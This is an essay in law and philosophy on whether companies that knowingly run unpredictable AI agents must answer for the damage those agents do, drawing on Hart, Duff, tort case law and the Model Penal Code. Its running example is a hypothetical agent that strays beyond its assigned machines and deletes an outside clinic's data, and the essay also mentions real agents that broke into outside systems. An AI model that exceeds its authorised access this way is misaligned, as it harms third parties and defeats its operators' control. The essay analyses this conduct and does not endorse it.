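# Responsibility for running a system known to be dangerous but impossible to predict

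## The claim and the kinds of responsibility it involves

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about who is responsible when things people use, such as animals, fires and machines, get out of control and do harm. The question is harder when someone runs a system knowing that it may do serious damage, but without being able to predict whether, when or how it will. Artificial intelligence has made this situation common. Companies now run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and nobody, including their makers, can predict everything an agent will do.

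Suppose a company plans to use an AI agent to maintain its computer network. In trials on a closed copy of the network, its engineers saw the agent occasionally go beyond the machines it was assigned and delete data on machines that represented outsiders' computers. They could not find what triggered this, and they cannot say whether it will happen in real use, or to whom. The company could keep paying people to do the work, but it switches the agent on. The agent can reach the computers of a clinic that has no dealings with the company and gains nothing from the savings.

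The claim is that anyone who knowingly runs such a system, when they could have chosen not to, must answer for the damage it causes, however it behaves. Being unable to predict the damage does not excuse them, and it does not entitle a company to keep the profits while others bear the losses.

### Two readings of the claim

The words "whichever way the system behaves" combine two questions. Suppose the agent wipes the clinic's appointment records. It may have been following its instructions. The company had told it to clear every machine that was sending hostile traffic, and an intruder was using the clinic's server to send some. Or the agent may have dropped its task and got into the clinic's server for no reason that anyone can reconstruct. On the harm reading, the claim is that the company must answer for the loss in both cases, because the clinic has lost its records either way. An opponent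 will reply that a company whose order was carried out is in a different position from one whose machine did something it never asked for.

Suppose the agent does its work for a year and no outsider loses anything. On the no-harm reading, the company still has something to answer for. Since there was no damage, this can only be its decision to expose the clinic and others to a chance of damage, which philosophers call risk imposition.

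A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who thinks people answer only for what they bring about can accept responsibility for harm the system causes, yet see nothing to answer for in a year when it causes none. Someone else may think that exposing people to danger always calls for an answer, but that a machine's wholly unforeseen action is nobody's doing. An argument that malfunction is no defence therefore doesn't establish responsibility for running the system during a year without harm. The law of compensation treats the two situations very differently, because a claimant without a loss has nothing to claim for. Criminal law separates them less sharply, since a driver can commit the offence of dangerous driving without hitting anyone.

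### What "responsible" can mean

In a 1967 essay, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to distinguish the senses of "responsibility". The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he drank himself senseless night after night, and he was responsible for the sinking of the ship, in which many people died. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and a court found him legally responsible for the loss of life and property. He always said that the winter storms were responsible. Karin Boxer's chapter in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility* quotes the passage in full and lists the four senses Hart drew from it: role-responsibility, causal responsibility, capacity-responsibility and liability-responsibility.

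Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. People, animals and storms all have it when they are a cause of what happened, so it implies no blame by itself. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to machine-learning systems and borrows a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose the clinic lost its records because the company was running the agent, the agent had a connection to the internet, and the clinic's server had a weak password. Those conditions were enough together, but the others were not enough without the company's decision to run the agent, so that decision was a cause. The weak password was also a cause by the same test, so causation alone cannot settle who has to answer for the loss.

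Role responsibility consists of the duties that go with a position. Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends go climbing and agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility. In the company, an engineer on the night shift may have the duty to watch the agent and stop it. Porter and colleagues add that the person who holds such a duty should be able to perform it. Their counterexample is a person expected to take over a self-driving car in an instant. Boxer extends the idea, arguing that being a moral agent is itself a role, with a standing duty to keep one's own conduct within what morality requires. If she is right, and if companies can have moral duties at all, the company owes the clinic some care even if no one appointed it the clinic's guardian.

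The doctors ascribed capacity-responsibility to the captain, meaning the ability to understand what law or morality requires, to reason about it and to act accordingly. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, redescribes it as the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, whether or not the explanation is any good. The agent deleted the records, but Porter and colleagues rule out looking to an AI system for the explanation because, they argue, it cannot choose not to act as it does. That reason is disputable, but they also report that most philosophers deny moral agency to AI systems and that no legal system treats them as legal persons. Companies are legal persons, and the prevailing view among philosophers is that institutions are also moral agents.

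### Answering, deserving blame and having to pay

Hart's remaining sense, liability-responsibility, covers several things that need separate names. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, gives the most useful division. He imagines a car owner who comes home to find the car badly damaged and a man who says that he drove into it. The owner would not blame him straight away, since it may not have been his fault, but would expect an explanation and could fairly criticise him for shrugging and walking off. Duff calls this stage answerability. The driver may justify the damage by saying that a small boy ran into the road and hitting the car was the only way to miss him. Or he may excuse it by saying that he looked after his own car properly and the steering still failed. Both replies accept that he has to account for the damage. He would deny that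 he has anything to answer for if he said that somebody else was driving, or that an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel. If he has no good reply, because he swerved for a snail or never had the steering checked, the owner may blame him. Duff calls this stage liability.

A company whose agent has gone off course is likely to say that the agent did it. In Duff's terms, this plea could be either an excuse or a denial of responsibility. If it is an excuse, like the plea that the steering failed, the company accepts that it must answer for what happened, and the clinic can ask how well it looked after the agent. If it is a denial, like the plea that another man was at the wheel, and it is true, the company would have nothing to answer for. Much of the dispute about autonomous machines is over which kind of plea this is.

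On Duff's account, answerability creates a presumption of blame, which stands until the person gives an answer that defeats it. In ordinary moral life, a person can be answerable without proof of fault. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by honest mistake still owes an explanation, though an easy one. In a criminal court, by contrast, the prosecution must normally prove both the act and the guilty state of mind before the defendant has anything to answer. Duff points to exceptions, such as the British offence of selling unsafe food. Proof of the sale is enough to make the shopkeeper answer, and she can avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. He calls this strict answerability, as distinct from strict liability, under which her precautions would be no defence.

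Unlike Duff, Porter and colleagues hold that it is reasonable to ask a person for reasons only if that person could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. On their view, a company that could not have foreseen any harm would have nothing to answer for, whereas on Duff's it would have to answer and could give its lack of foresight as the answer. The two views differ less about a company that has seen the test results than about one surprised by the damage. Still, Duff's usage is more useful for the present question because it lets us judge the plea of unpredictability on its merits rather than excusing the company from answering at all.

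Duff's "liability" covers both deserving blame and being open to conviction, though one can also be true without the other. Blameworthiness means deserving blame because one had no adequate justification or excuse. Philosophers usually tie it to control and knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three common conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, an ability to consider the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The company had only partial control and knowledge. It controlled whether the agent ran but not what the agent then did, and it knew that damage might occur but not what damage or when.

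Liability, in the narrower sense, means having to bear a consequence, such as paying compensation or being punished. Gardner gives the example of an insurer that must pay for storm damage to his house, although the insurer did nothing wrong and a storm cannot do wrong. So someone can be liable even when nobody is to blame.

The company can be in many combinations of these positions. Suppose it tested the agent for months, blocked its access to outside addresses, hired specialists to look for ways round the barrier, and kept staff ready to stop the agent. It used the agent only because the network served ambulances and people alone could not keep it running. The agent still got out through a flaw that nobody had found, and the clinic lost its records. The company must explain itself to the clinic because its own decision led to the loss, but its explanation may be good enough to clear it of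 blame. Whether it must also pay is a separate question, because some legal rules require payment regardless of fault.

If the company instead ran the agent with no barrier because barriers slowed the work down, it has a poor answer. The clinic can accuse it of running a risk without good reason, which is reckless if the company saw the risk and negligent if it should have seen it but didn't. If the same careless company gets through the year without an accident, it has caused no damage and owes no compensation. Under the no-harm reading, the dispute is over whether it still deserves blame.

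### Operators and opaque systems

The operator of a system is the person or organisation that decides to run it and could have chosen not to. In the example this is the company, not the night-shift engineer, although engineers often use the word for whoever sits at the controls. The difference matters because people tend to blame the person nearest the machine. Porter and colleagues call this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the shock of a crash. One of their examples is the self-driving Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Uber was the operator by the definition above. Porter and colleagues write that the safety driver had been negligent, but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures, and that prosecutors did not charge the Uber division behind the vehicle.

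A developer that tests its own model is the model's operator during the test, even if no customer has ever used it. A firm that buys the model and puts it to work is the operator of that use. There may thus be more than one operator, and the definition does not divide the blame among them. It is difficult to make a clear case for holding any one party responsible or for any particular split, though people are tempted to turn either to the institutions that deploy automated systems or to the teams that built them, as the Blog of the APA (2023) observes. The same difficulty arises within large organisations, where Goetze's *Mind the Gap* describes a dilution of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate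 testing and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. Where nobody can tell which individual made a decision, Porter and colleagues suggest initially attributing it to the institution. Defining the operator by the decision to run the system has much the same effect. It also excludes people without a real choice, such as a clerk whose employer orders her to use the software.

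A system is opaque when its operator cannot use its inner workings to predict or fully explain what it will do. Some systems are opaque only to outsiders. Judges in several American states have relied on computer-generated risk scores in sentencing and parole without fully understanding how the scores were calculated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this partly to the algorithm being proprietary. A vendor can remove that kind of opacity by publishing its method.

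Present AI models are opaque to their makers as well. Engineers write a training procedure rather than rules for the model to follow. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well on examples and tasks, and the model's behaviour comes from the interplay of those numbers. The makers can read every number and still not know how the model will handle a new request. Porter and colleagues call such systems under-specified, meaning that they achieve goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which makes their outputs less certain than those of ordinary software. Researchers can trace some of a model's internal steps, but not enough to predict its behaviour in general. Agents are harder to predict, because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. The makers can nevertheless know a good deal about an opaque system. The company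 cannot say what triggers its agent's harmful behaviour, but its engineers have seen the agent delete data that it should not have touched.

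## How danger can be foreseen when behaviour cannot be predicted

If the agent deletes the clinic's appointment records, the company is probably right to say that nobody could have predicted it. The engineers would have had to know beforehand that the agent would get into this clinic's server, on this day and by this route. But the damage was still foreseeable if they had good reason to think that the agent might damage outsiders' data. Similarly, someone who lets a dog with a history of biting loose in a playground can hardly claim afterwards that the danger was unforeseeable, even though they could not have said which child it would bite, or whether it would bite anyone that afternoon.

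After the trials, the engineers were in a similar position. They could not predict what would trigger the harm, when it would happen or who would suffer it, but they knew what kind of damage was possible and that it could affect people outside the company. Herstein, in *Legal Luck*, points out that someone who can foresee an outcome often has a chance to avoid it or make it less likely. The company had that chance even though it could not predict the agent's steps, because it could keep the agent off the internet or not run it at all.

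### Small chances over many days

Suppose that on each day the agent runs there is a 1 in 200 chance of serious damage, whatever happened on the days before. An engineer who says every morning that nothing will go wrong that day will be right 199 times out of 200 on average. But the chance of damage at least once in 100 days is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. That chance passes one half on the 139th day and reaches about 84% after a year, so damage is likely over the year even though it is unlikely on any given day. A company that plans to run the agent for a year has to consider the risk over the whole year, even if it renews its decision every morning.

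The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every day, but the engineers may be unsure whether the agent is dangerous. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 1 in 100 chance of doing damage each day. The chance of damage on the first day is still 1 in 200, but the chance over 100 days is lower, at about 32%, because a harmless agent stays harmless however long it runs. Days without damage are then some evidence of safety, and after 100 of them the engineers should lower their estimate of the chance that the agent is dangerous from 50% to about 27%. They can rely on that estimate only while the agent and its surroundings stay much the same, since a new tool or a new version of the model could raise the risk again.

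### How much detail foresight requires

Judges have had to decide how closely a person must foresee a harm to be liable for it. The leading case arose from a fire in Sydney Harbour in 1951. Engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Two days later, molten metal from the welding set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire spread to the wharf. The wharf's owners sued Overseas Tankship, which had chartered the ship.

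Under the older English rule, a careless person was liable for every direct consequence. In *Re Polemis* (1921), stevedores let a plank fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark, lit petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The charterers had to pay, although nobody could have expected the spark. The Privy Council in London, then hearing appeals from Australia, abandoned this rule in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound*, and limited liability to damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The trial judge had found that Overseas Tankship could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, so the company did not have to pay for the fire. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, but the court held that being liable for one kind of damage does not make someone liable for another kind that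 was unforeseeable.

Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered an accident that was foreseeable in kind but strange in its details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea, leaving an open manhole under a canvas tent surrounded by lighted paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, came to explore, and the younger one knocked a lamp into the hole, where it broke. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was terribly burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen the explosion. The Lords reversed the decision because children who play with paraffin lamps may well burn themselves. It was no defence that these burns happened in an extraordinary way or were worse than anyone would have expected. Lord Reid wrote that the accident had come from "a known source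 of danger" that "behaved in an unpredictable way", which would also describe the company's agent.

On this approach, it is enough that the company could foresee the loss of outsiders' data, even if it could not foresee the weak password or the commands that the agent used. Lord Reid accepted a limit. If the ceiling of a tea room falls and knocks over an urn, scalding a child, the fact that the manageress should have moved the children away from the urn does not by itself make her liable. Likewise, if lightning destroys the clinic's server while the agent is connected to it, the agent's dangerous tendencies are irrelevant to the company's liability.

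A test based on kinds is difficult to apply because the same event belongs to many kinds. One of the Scottish judges thought the explosion differed in kind from anything the workmen could have foreseen, but Lord Jenkins, in the House of Lords, thought the distinction between burning and exploding too fine. The clinic's loss was unforeseeable if the company may describe it as "deletion of medical appointments through a hijacked update tool", but almost anything is foreseeable if the clinic may call it "harm caused by a computer". In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, an article on legal responsibility for AI, Rane reports the legal realists' complaint that judges first decide who is to blame and then fit foreseeability to the result. She also cites experiments in which people rated a harm as more foreseeable when it happened to a vulnerable person, such as a child. A clinic's loss may therefore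 look more foreseeable in hindsight than the same loss at a car wash.

The choice of description is less arbitrary if we ask which descriptions would have given the operator a reason to take precautions. The danger of burns was a reason to leave someone guarding the tent, and a guard would have prevented the explosion too. The danger that the agent might delete outsiders' data was a reason to block its access to outside machines, which would have protected the clinic whatever route the agent took. "Harm caused by a computer" is too vague to have helped the engineers choose a precaution. Some borderline cases remain, but a company cannot make a harm unforeseeable just by describing it in more detail.

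### Harm of the wrong sort

A person can also do something dangerous and cause harm unrelated to the danger. In a standard example, someone hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on another person's foot and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, but the toe was broken by the gun's weight, and a heavy toy could have done the same. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a careless person is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless, as Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) explain. Zipursky (2009) adds that American negligence law uses foreseeability separately to decide whether there was a duty, whether someone broke it, and whether the resulting harm falls within its scope. The broken toe falls outside that scope, even though handing over the gun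 was careless.

*Negligence in the Air* describes a view on which a person's negligence is always towards a particular person and with respect to a particular harm. On that view, the company may be negligent towards the clinic with respect to harm to its data. A courier might instead drop the agent's server on a visitor's foot while delivering it. The visitor would not have been hurt if the company had not decided to use the agent, but the injury is unrelated to what made the agent dangerous.

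The same rule works against an operator who argues that the machine's unexpected act came between the operator's decision and the harm. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, quotes the American judge Richard Posner's observation that a zoo cannot escape liability for letting a tiger out by saying that the tiger did the mauling. The zoo was supposed to keep the tiger in because it might maul someone. Likewise, if the company should have kept its agent off outside machines because the agent might attack them, an attack is exactly what the precaution was meant to prevent. Whether the company had enough control to deserve blame is a separate question.

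### What the company knew

Two companies can cause the same foreseeable harm with very different degrees of fault. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state criminal statutes, distinguishes four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them in that order, from most to least culpable.

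Under the *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, which follow the Code closely, people act purposely with respect to a result if causing it is their "conscious object". A manager who connected the agent to the internet in the hope that it would wipe the clinic's records would be acting purposely, even though the chance of success was only 1 in 200, because purpose depends on what the person is trying to bring about.

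People act knowingly with respect to a result if they are practically certain that it will follow, even if they don't want it. Suppose the agent had deleted outsiders' data within an hour in every trial, and the company still switched it on to save wages. The company would know that damage would follow, even without knowing whose data would be deleted first. A 39% chance is far from practical certainty, but a daily risk of 1 in 200 gives a more than 99% chance of at least one incident over three years. If lawyers treated that as knowledge, a railway could count as knowingly causing deaths merely by running trains for long enough, so there is reason not to add up small risks when defining a crime. A company that plans to run the agent for three years still has to expect damage and plan for it.

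Recklessness fits the running example best. Under the Code, it means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The directors have read the trial report and understand that the agent may attack outsiders, yet they run it anyway. They therefore have the awareness recklessness requires, but they are reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. A company with strong precautions and an urgent need for the agent might run it with the same awareness and not be reckless.

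A company is negligent if it should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. Its engineers may have filed the trial logs without reading them, or it may have run no trials of an agent with access to the whole internet. The Code again requires a gross departure, this time from the care that a reasonable person would take, so negligence is harder to prove under the Code than in an ordinary civil claim. A company that ran thorough trials, read the results and found no sign of danger may have none of the four states of mind.

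### Ignorance and its causes

Knowing about a danger makes an operator more culpable, so an operator may prefer not to find out. Suppose a director strongly suspects that the agent is already inside the clinic's server and tells the engineers not to open the logs. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The director therefore counts as knowing that the agent is in the server.

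That provision covers existing facts, not future results. If the director cancels further trials because they might reveal something worse, he doesn't yet know that damage will follow, but he is consciously leaving a risk unexamined, which can be reckless. Rane thinks the problem is widespread. AI developers are in the best position to discover harmful behaviour, but in her view they have little incentive to investigate it thoroughly or publish what they find. She argues that they should have a positive duty to test their systems. Without one, a rule that counted only actual knowledge would favour the developers that tested least.

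People can be ignorant without having deliberately avoided the truth. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), an article in moral philosophy, discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving the baby too much oxygen. He thinks the treatment is safe because he has not kept up with the medical journals. Smith separates his failure to keep up with the journals from the treatment he later gives in good faith, and asks whether he is to blame for both or only for the first. The same question arises when a company skips its trials and then runs the agent, honestly believing it is safe. Even someone who blames the company only for skipping the trials can say that its ignorance was its own fault.

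Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), doubt that people are often to blame for harm they cause through ignorance. Suppose a manager ran the agent without trials because he sincerely believed the seller's assurance that it was safe. They argue that he is to blame for the damage only if he is to blame for his belief, and to blame for his belief only if he earlier neglected some inquiry. But he may have neglected it because he sincerely thought it unnecessary, and then the same question arises about that belief. He is to blame only if the chain leads back to a moment when he knowingly did wrong. Zimmerman thinks such moments are rarer than people suppose, and Rosen argues that outsiders can seldom be confident that one occurred.

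The company that has read its trial report knows about the danger, so it cannot use Rosen's argument to plead ignorance of the facts. But Rosen also applies the argument to moral ignorance, so a director who knew the odds but sincerely believed it was acceptable to impose them on the clinic might escape blame. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance even if they never knowingly neglected an inquiry, as long as they could reasonably have known better and failed to because of faults such as laziness or overconfidence. His reply is especially persuasive for a company, which can set up a procedure for questioning its assumptions and has time to follow it before switching the agent on.

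If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, then mainly fewer people deserve blame. The company would still have to explain why it believed the agent was safe, and it might still have to pay. Herstein quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that a man born clumsy may be forgiven "in the courts of Heaven" but that his neighbours still require him to meet their standard. Judges usually ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, regardless of what the particular defendant could have foreseen.

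### How much evidence is enough

The Privy Council considered the *Wagon Mound* fire again in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), when the owners of two damaged ships sued the same company. This time the claimants won, because the evidence was different. In the first case, if the wharf's owners had argued that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, the company could have replied that the wharf's own manager, who had let the welding resume, should have foreseen it too. At the time, that would have defeated their claim. The owners of the damaged ships did not have this problem. The trial judge in their case found that the ship's officers would have regarded a fire as possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council held that a competent chief engineer would have recognised a real risk, and that there was no excuse for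 ignoring it when he could have stopped the spill at no cost.

The Privy Council contrasted this with *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and struck a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, and the chance that one would hit somebody was perhaps once in thousands of years. The Privy Council considered even this injury "plainly foreseeable". The club had escaped liability because the risk was so small that a reasonable person could decide to do nothing about it. On this view, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the operator's position would regard it as a real possibility rather than a far-fetched one. Its likelihood matters afterwards, in deciding whether the operator was justified in running the risk.

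Other authorities set a higher standard. Herstein describes the usual test as whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm as a "likely" outcome, and in *Hughes* Lord Jenkins quoted an older statement that a remote possibility of injury is not enough. If "likely" means more likely than not, even a 39% chance of damage over 100 days would not meet the test. The lower standard is better for the present question, because requiring likelihood would excuse someone who ran a grave but improbable risk for no reason, as the ship's engineer did. The lower standard also does not require operators to guard against everything. Under a comment in the *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302*, an earlier edition of the American summary, a person may disregard even a natural disaster that has happened before if it is so rare that the burden of guarding against it would be out of all proportion to the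 risk. The comment's example is a hurricane that struck a New England city in 1938, with none as strong on record in the previous 130 years.

A harm from an opaque system counts as foreseen, not just conceivable, when the operator has a specific reason to expect that kind of harm from that system in that use. The reason may be an incident in a trial of the system, or something known about similar systems or about what this one can reach. No set probability marks the threshold, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about whether a case meets it. In *Long v Turk*, a Kansas case against a handgun owner over a young person's death, the judges left foreseeability to whoever decides the facts, unless reasonable people could reach only one conclusion.

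Foreseeability is harder to judge when the only warning is vague. Suppose the company had seen nothing wrong in trials, but the agent's manual said that AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly. Rane argues that ordinary users cannot be expected to anticipate such behaviour, whereas developers know to expect surprises. One of her examples is Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which filled a vending machine with metal cubes after Anthropic put it in charge of the machine. But if knowing that an AI may do something strange were enough, every harm it caused would be foreseeable, including harms nobody could have prepared for. The warning becomes more useful once the company considers what the agent has access to. An agent that can run commands on outside machines could delete the clinic's records, while one that can only read a single file could not, however strangely it behaves. Rane similarly suggests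 that courts ask whether unpredictable behaviour could lead to serious harm in the use at hand, and whether a human can override it.

Engineers may also disagree about the odds. Suppose one estimates the chance of damage at 1 in 200 a day and another at 1 in 20,000. Over 100 days, the chance is about 39% by the first estimate and 0.5% by the second. A company that gives both estimates equal weight should put the chance at about 20%. It cannot adopt the lower figure just because the higher one is in dispute, since both engineers accept that the risk exists and disagree only about its size. If the second engineer instead thought that a fault in the test network had caused the deletions, the company would have to find out whether the danger was real, and a further trial might settle it.

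### Behaviour that nobody has seen before

Courts find companies negligent when the companies could foresee that their products might cause harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who studies autonomous systems, says in a *New York Times* article that The Indian Express reprinted in October 2026 that this could be difficult to show if an AI model behaved harmfully for the first time. It may also be difficult to prove intent to harm, which some crimes require. He warns that the result could be "victims without perpetrators". Other legal experts in the article say that a company's liability can increase if it knew that its product might carry out a hack.

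A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the agent has a 1 in 200 chance of doing damage each day, a 100-day trial has about a 61% chance of showing no damage. The company would have to test the agent for 598 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident. So it cannot conclude from a clean 100-day trial that the agent is safe, although it needs some other reason to think the agent is dangerous.

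Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on whether the kind of harm was new or only the particular event. If the agent had often left its assigned machines in trials but had never deleted an outsider's data, a careful engineer could still have foreseen the first deletion. The explosion in Edinburgh was new to everyone involved, but the Post Office was still liable for the burns. Calo's objection is strongest when the harm is of an unexpected kind. Suppose the company had good reason to worry only about deleted data, but the agent writes to the clinic's patients in a doctor's name, and one of them stops taking a medicine and falls ill. If nothing in the trials, the agent's access or the record of similar systems pointed to this kind of danger, the company has a good defence to the charge that it should have foreseen the illness.

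Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, accept that an AI system's independence can hide what the people behind it intended or could foresee. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request alone doesn't show that he expected this. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the system's observable features: how it pursues goals, what it can predict and what safeguards it has. Such evidence could show what a careful developer would have discovered. But an operator may be unable to predict a result that the agent can, so courts would still need evidence of what the operator had seen or should have checked.

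The defence that nothing like this has happened before does not last long, because one operator's incident is a warning to the others. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, the Privy Council noted that the ship's engineer probably ought to have known that this kind of oil had caught fire on water before, even though it had not happened to his ship. An AI company should likewise know what other companies' agents have done. Agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and others broke into outside systems in 2026, so a company whose agent does the same will find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected it.

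## The argument that the operator is responsible either way

A company that foresaw the danger can still try to deny responsibility for the damage. If the agent did what the company wanted, the company can say the loss of the clinic's records was only a side effect. If the agent did something else, the company can say it never wanted that to happen. The following argument is meant to answer both replies.

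1. The operator knows that running the system exposes other people to serious damage of a certain kind.
2. The operator runs the system freely and could refrain.
3. If damage of that kind comes from the system doing what the operator intended, the operator must answer for it as the effect of a plan carried out.
4. If damage of that kind comes from the system departing from what the operator intended, the operator must answer for it, because such departures were the risk that the operator knowingly ran.
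5. Damage of that kind always comes in one of these two ways.

So if damage of that kind happens, the operator must answer for it, whichever way the system behaved.

The company in the example meets premises 1 and 2 because it knows from its trials that the agent may delete outsiders' data, and it could keep paying people to maintain the network. Premise 3 applies if the agent wipes the clinic's server while following the order to clear hostile machines, and premise 4 applies if it wipes the server after dropping its task.

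### What the premises prove

Logicians call this form of argument a constructive dilemma: P or Q; if P, then R; if Q, then R; therefore R. For example, if a walker can cross a river only by the bridge or the ford, and either route will make her late, then she will be late. Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Here P is that the damage came from the system doing what the operator intended, Q is that it came from the system departing from that intention, and R is that the operator must answer for the damage. Premises 1 and 2 support premises 3 and 4, which would be much less plausible if the operator knew of no danger or ran the system at gunpoint.

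This form of argument is useful when a system is opaque. The clinic may never find out whether the agent was following its order or had abandoned it, and the company may not know either. If the company must answer in both cases, it cannot delay answering until someone settles which is true.

The company owes an explanation in both cases, but the argument does not show that it is equally to blame. If it orders the agent to wipe a server that it knows is the clinic's, it knowingly harms the clinic. If the agent strays, the company has at most taken an unjustified risk, which is usually less serious. But if the company gave the order to stop an attack on a hospital, and accepted the risk of straying just to save wages, its explanation for the straying would be the worse of the two.

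The argument also applies only once damage has happened, so it does not settle the no-harm reading of the claim.

### Damage that the operator foresaw but did not want

Premise 3 covers all damage that comes from the system doing what the operator intended, even damage the operator did not intend. Suppose the company knows that some of the machines sending hostile traffic belong to the intruder's victims, and that clearing them will destroy data. It wants only to stop the traffic and would prefer that the clinic's records survive, so it may object that losing them was never part of its plan.

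Many philosophers think this matters morally. Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm intentionally would be wrong. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory knowing that some nearby civilians will die, and another kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Defenders of the doctrine say the first pilot may have acted permissibly and the second did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as they do not intend the death.

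The modern doctrine usually has four conditions, a form that PhilPapers' *The Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Gury and Mangan. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must intend only the good effect. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for allowing it must be serious enough.

The company's order might meet all four. Stopping an attack is a good aim, and the attack may be serious enough to justify losing the records. But losing them may be a means of stopping the attack, because to wipe a server is to delete what is on it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. If the company may say that it intended only to blank the disk, almost anyone could say that they did not intend the harm they caused.

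Even if the order passes the test, the company still has to answer to the clinic. It would have to say that it knew the records might be lost, that it did not aim at their loss, and that it had a strong enough reason to accept the risk. Like Duff's driver, it would be justifying the order, and so accepting that it had to account for the damage. Double effect therefore bears on whether the company was permitted to give the order and how much blame it deserves. People who reject the doctrine, as many consequentialists do, do not think that the difference between intending and foreseeing harm affects what is permissible, so they have even less reason to excuse the company from answering.

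*Versari in re illicita y voluntario indirecto en la escolástica tomista* (Miranda Montecinos, 2022) explains that Aquinas's followers called a harm "indirectly voluntary" if the person did not intend it but foresaw it, or could and should have foreseen it, as a certain, probable or possible result of what he did. Such a harm could count against him because it was partly voluntary, but since it was only partly so, he could justify it if it followed from a lawful act that was necessary for a proportionately important good. On this view, people need to justify only harms that are already in some sense their doing.

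### The tiger's keeper and the demolition blaster

An operator is more likely to dispute premise 4, since it did not want the departure and may have tried to prevent it. Suppose a man raises a tiger by hand and trains it to walk to its feeding cage every evening. It does so for six years, but one evening it turns round and mauls a neighbour, and he cannot say why. He can truthfully point to the training and the six years, but the neighbour may still ask why he kept a tiger. When he decided to keep it, he accepted the chance that it would one day do something like this, so he cannot treat the mauling as an accident unconnected with his decision. He may have a good answer, such as that he was breeding an endangered species behind two fences, and then he may not deserve blame.

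The chance of a mauling was the main reason not to keep a tiger, so the keeper cannot explain why he kept it without explaining why he thought that chance acceptable. This is a problem for an opponent who says that the keeper answers for keeping the tiger but not for the mauling. The premise does not cover a visitor who trips over the tiger's water bowl, since that was not the danger the keeper knowingly accepted.

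English law has been harsher on the owners of wild animals than premise 4 requires. In a 1957 case, a circus elephant chased a dog, injuring a performer, Mrs Behrens, and damaging her booth. Casebriefs' *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd* states that the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for damage it does when out of control, even if the animal is tame. This rule determines who pays for the damage, and it may exist for practical reasons, such as encouraging owners to build better fences, so it is only indirect evidence that owners are morally answerable.

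The later English rule for animals of ordinary species is closer to the argument. Under the Animals Act 1971, quoted in a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, a keeper is liable if several conditions hold. One is that the animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or that any such damage was likely to be severe. Another is that the keeper knew of the characteristics that made this likely. A normally gentle dog can meet these conditions, and so could an agent that behaves well on most days.

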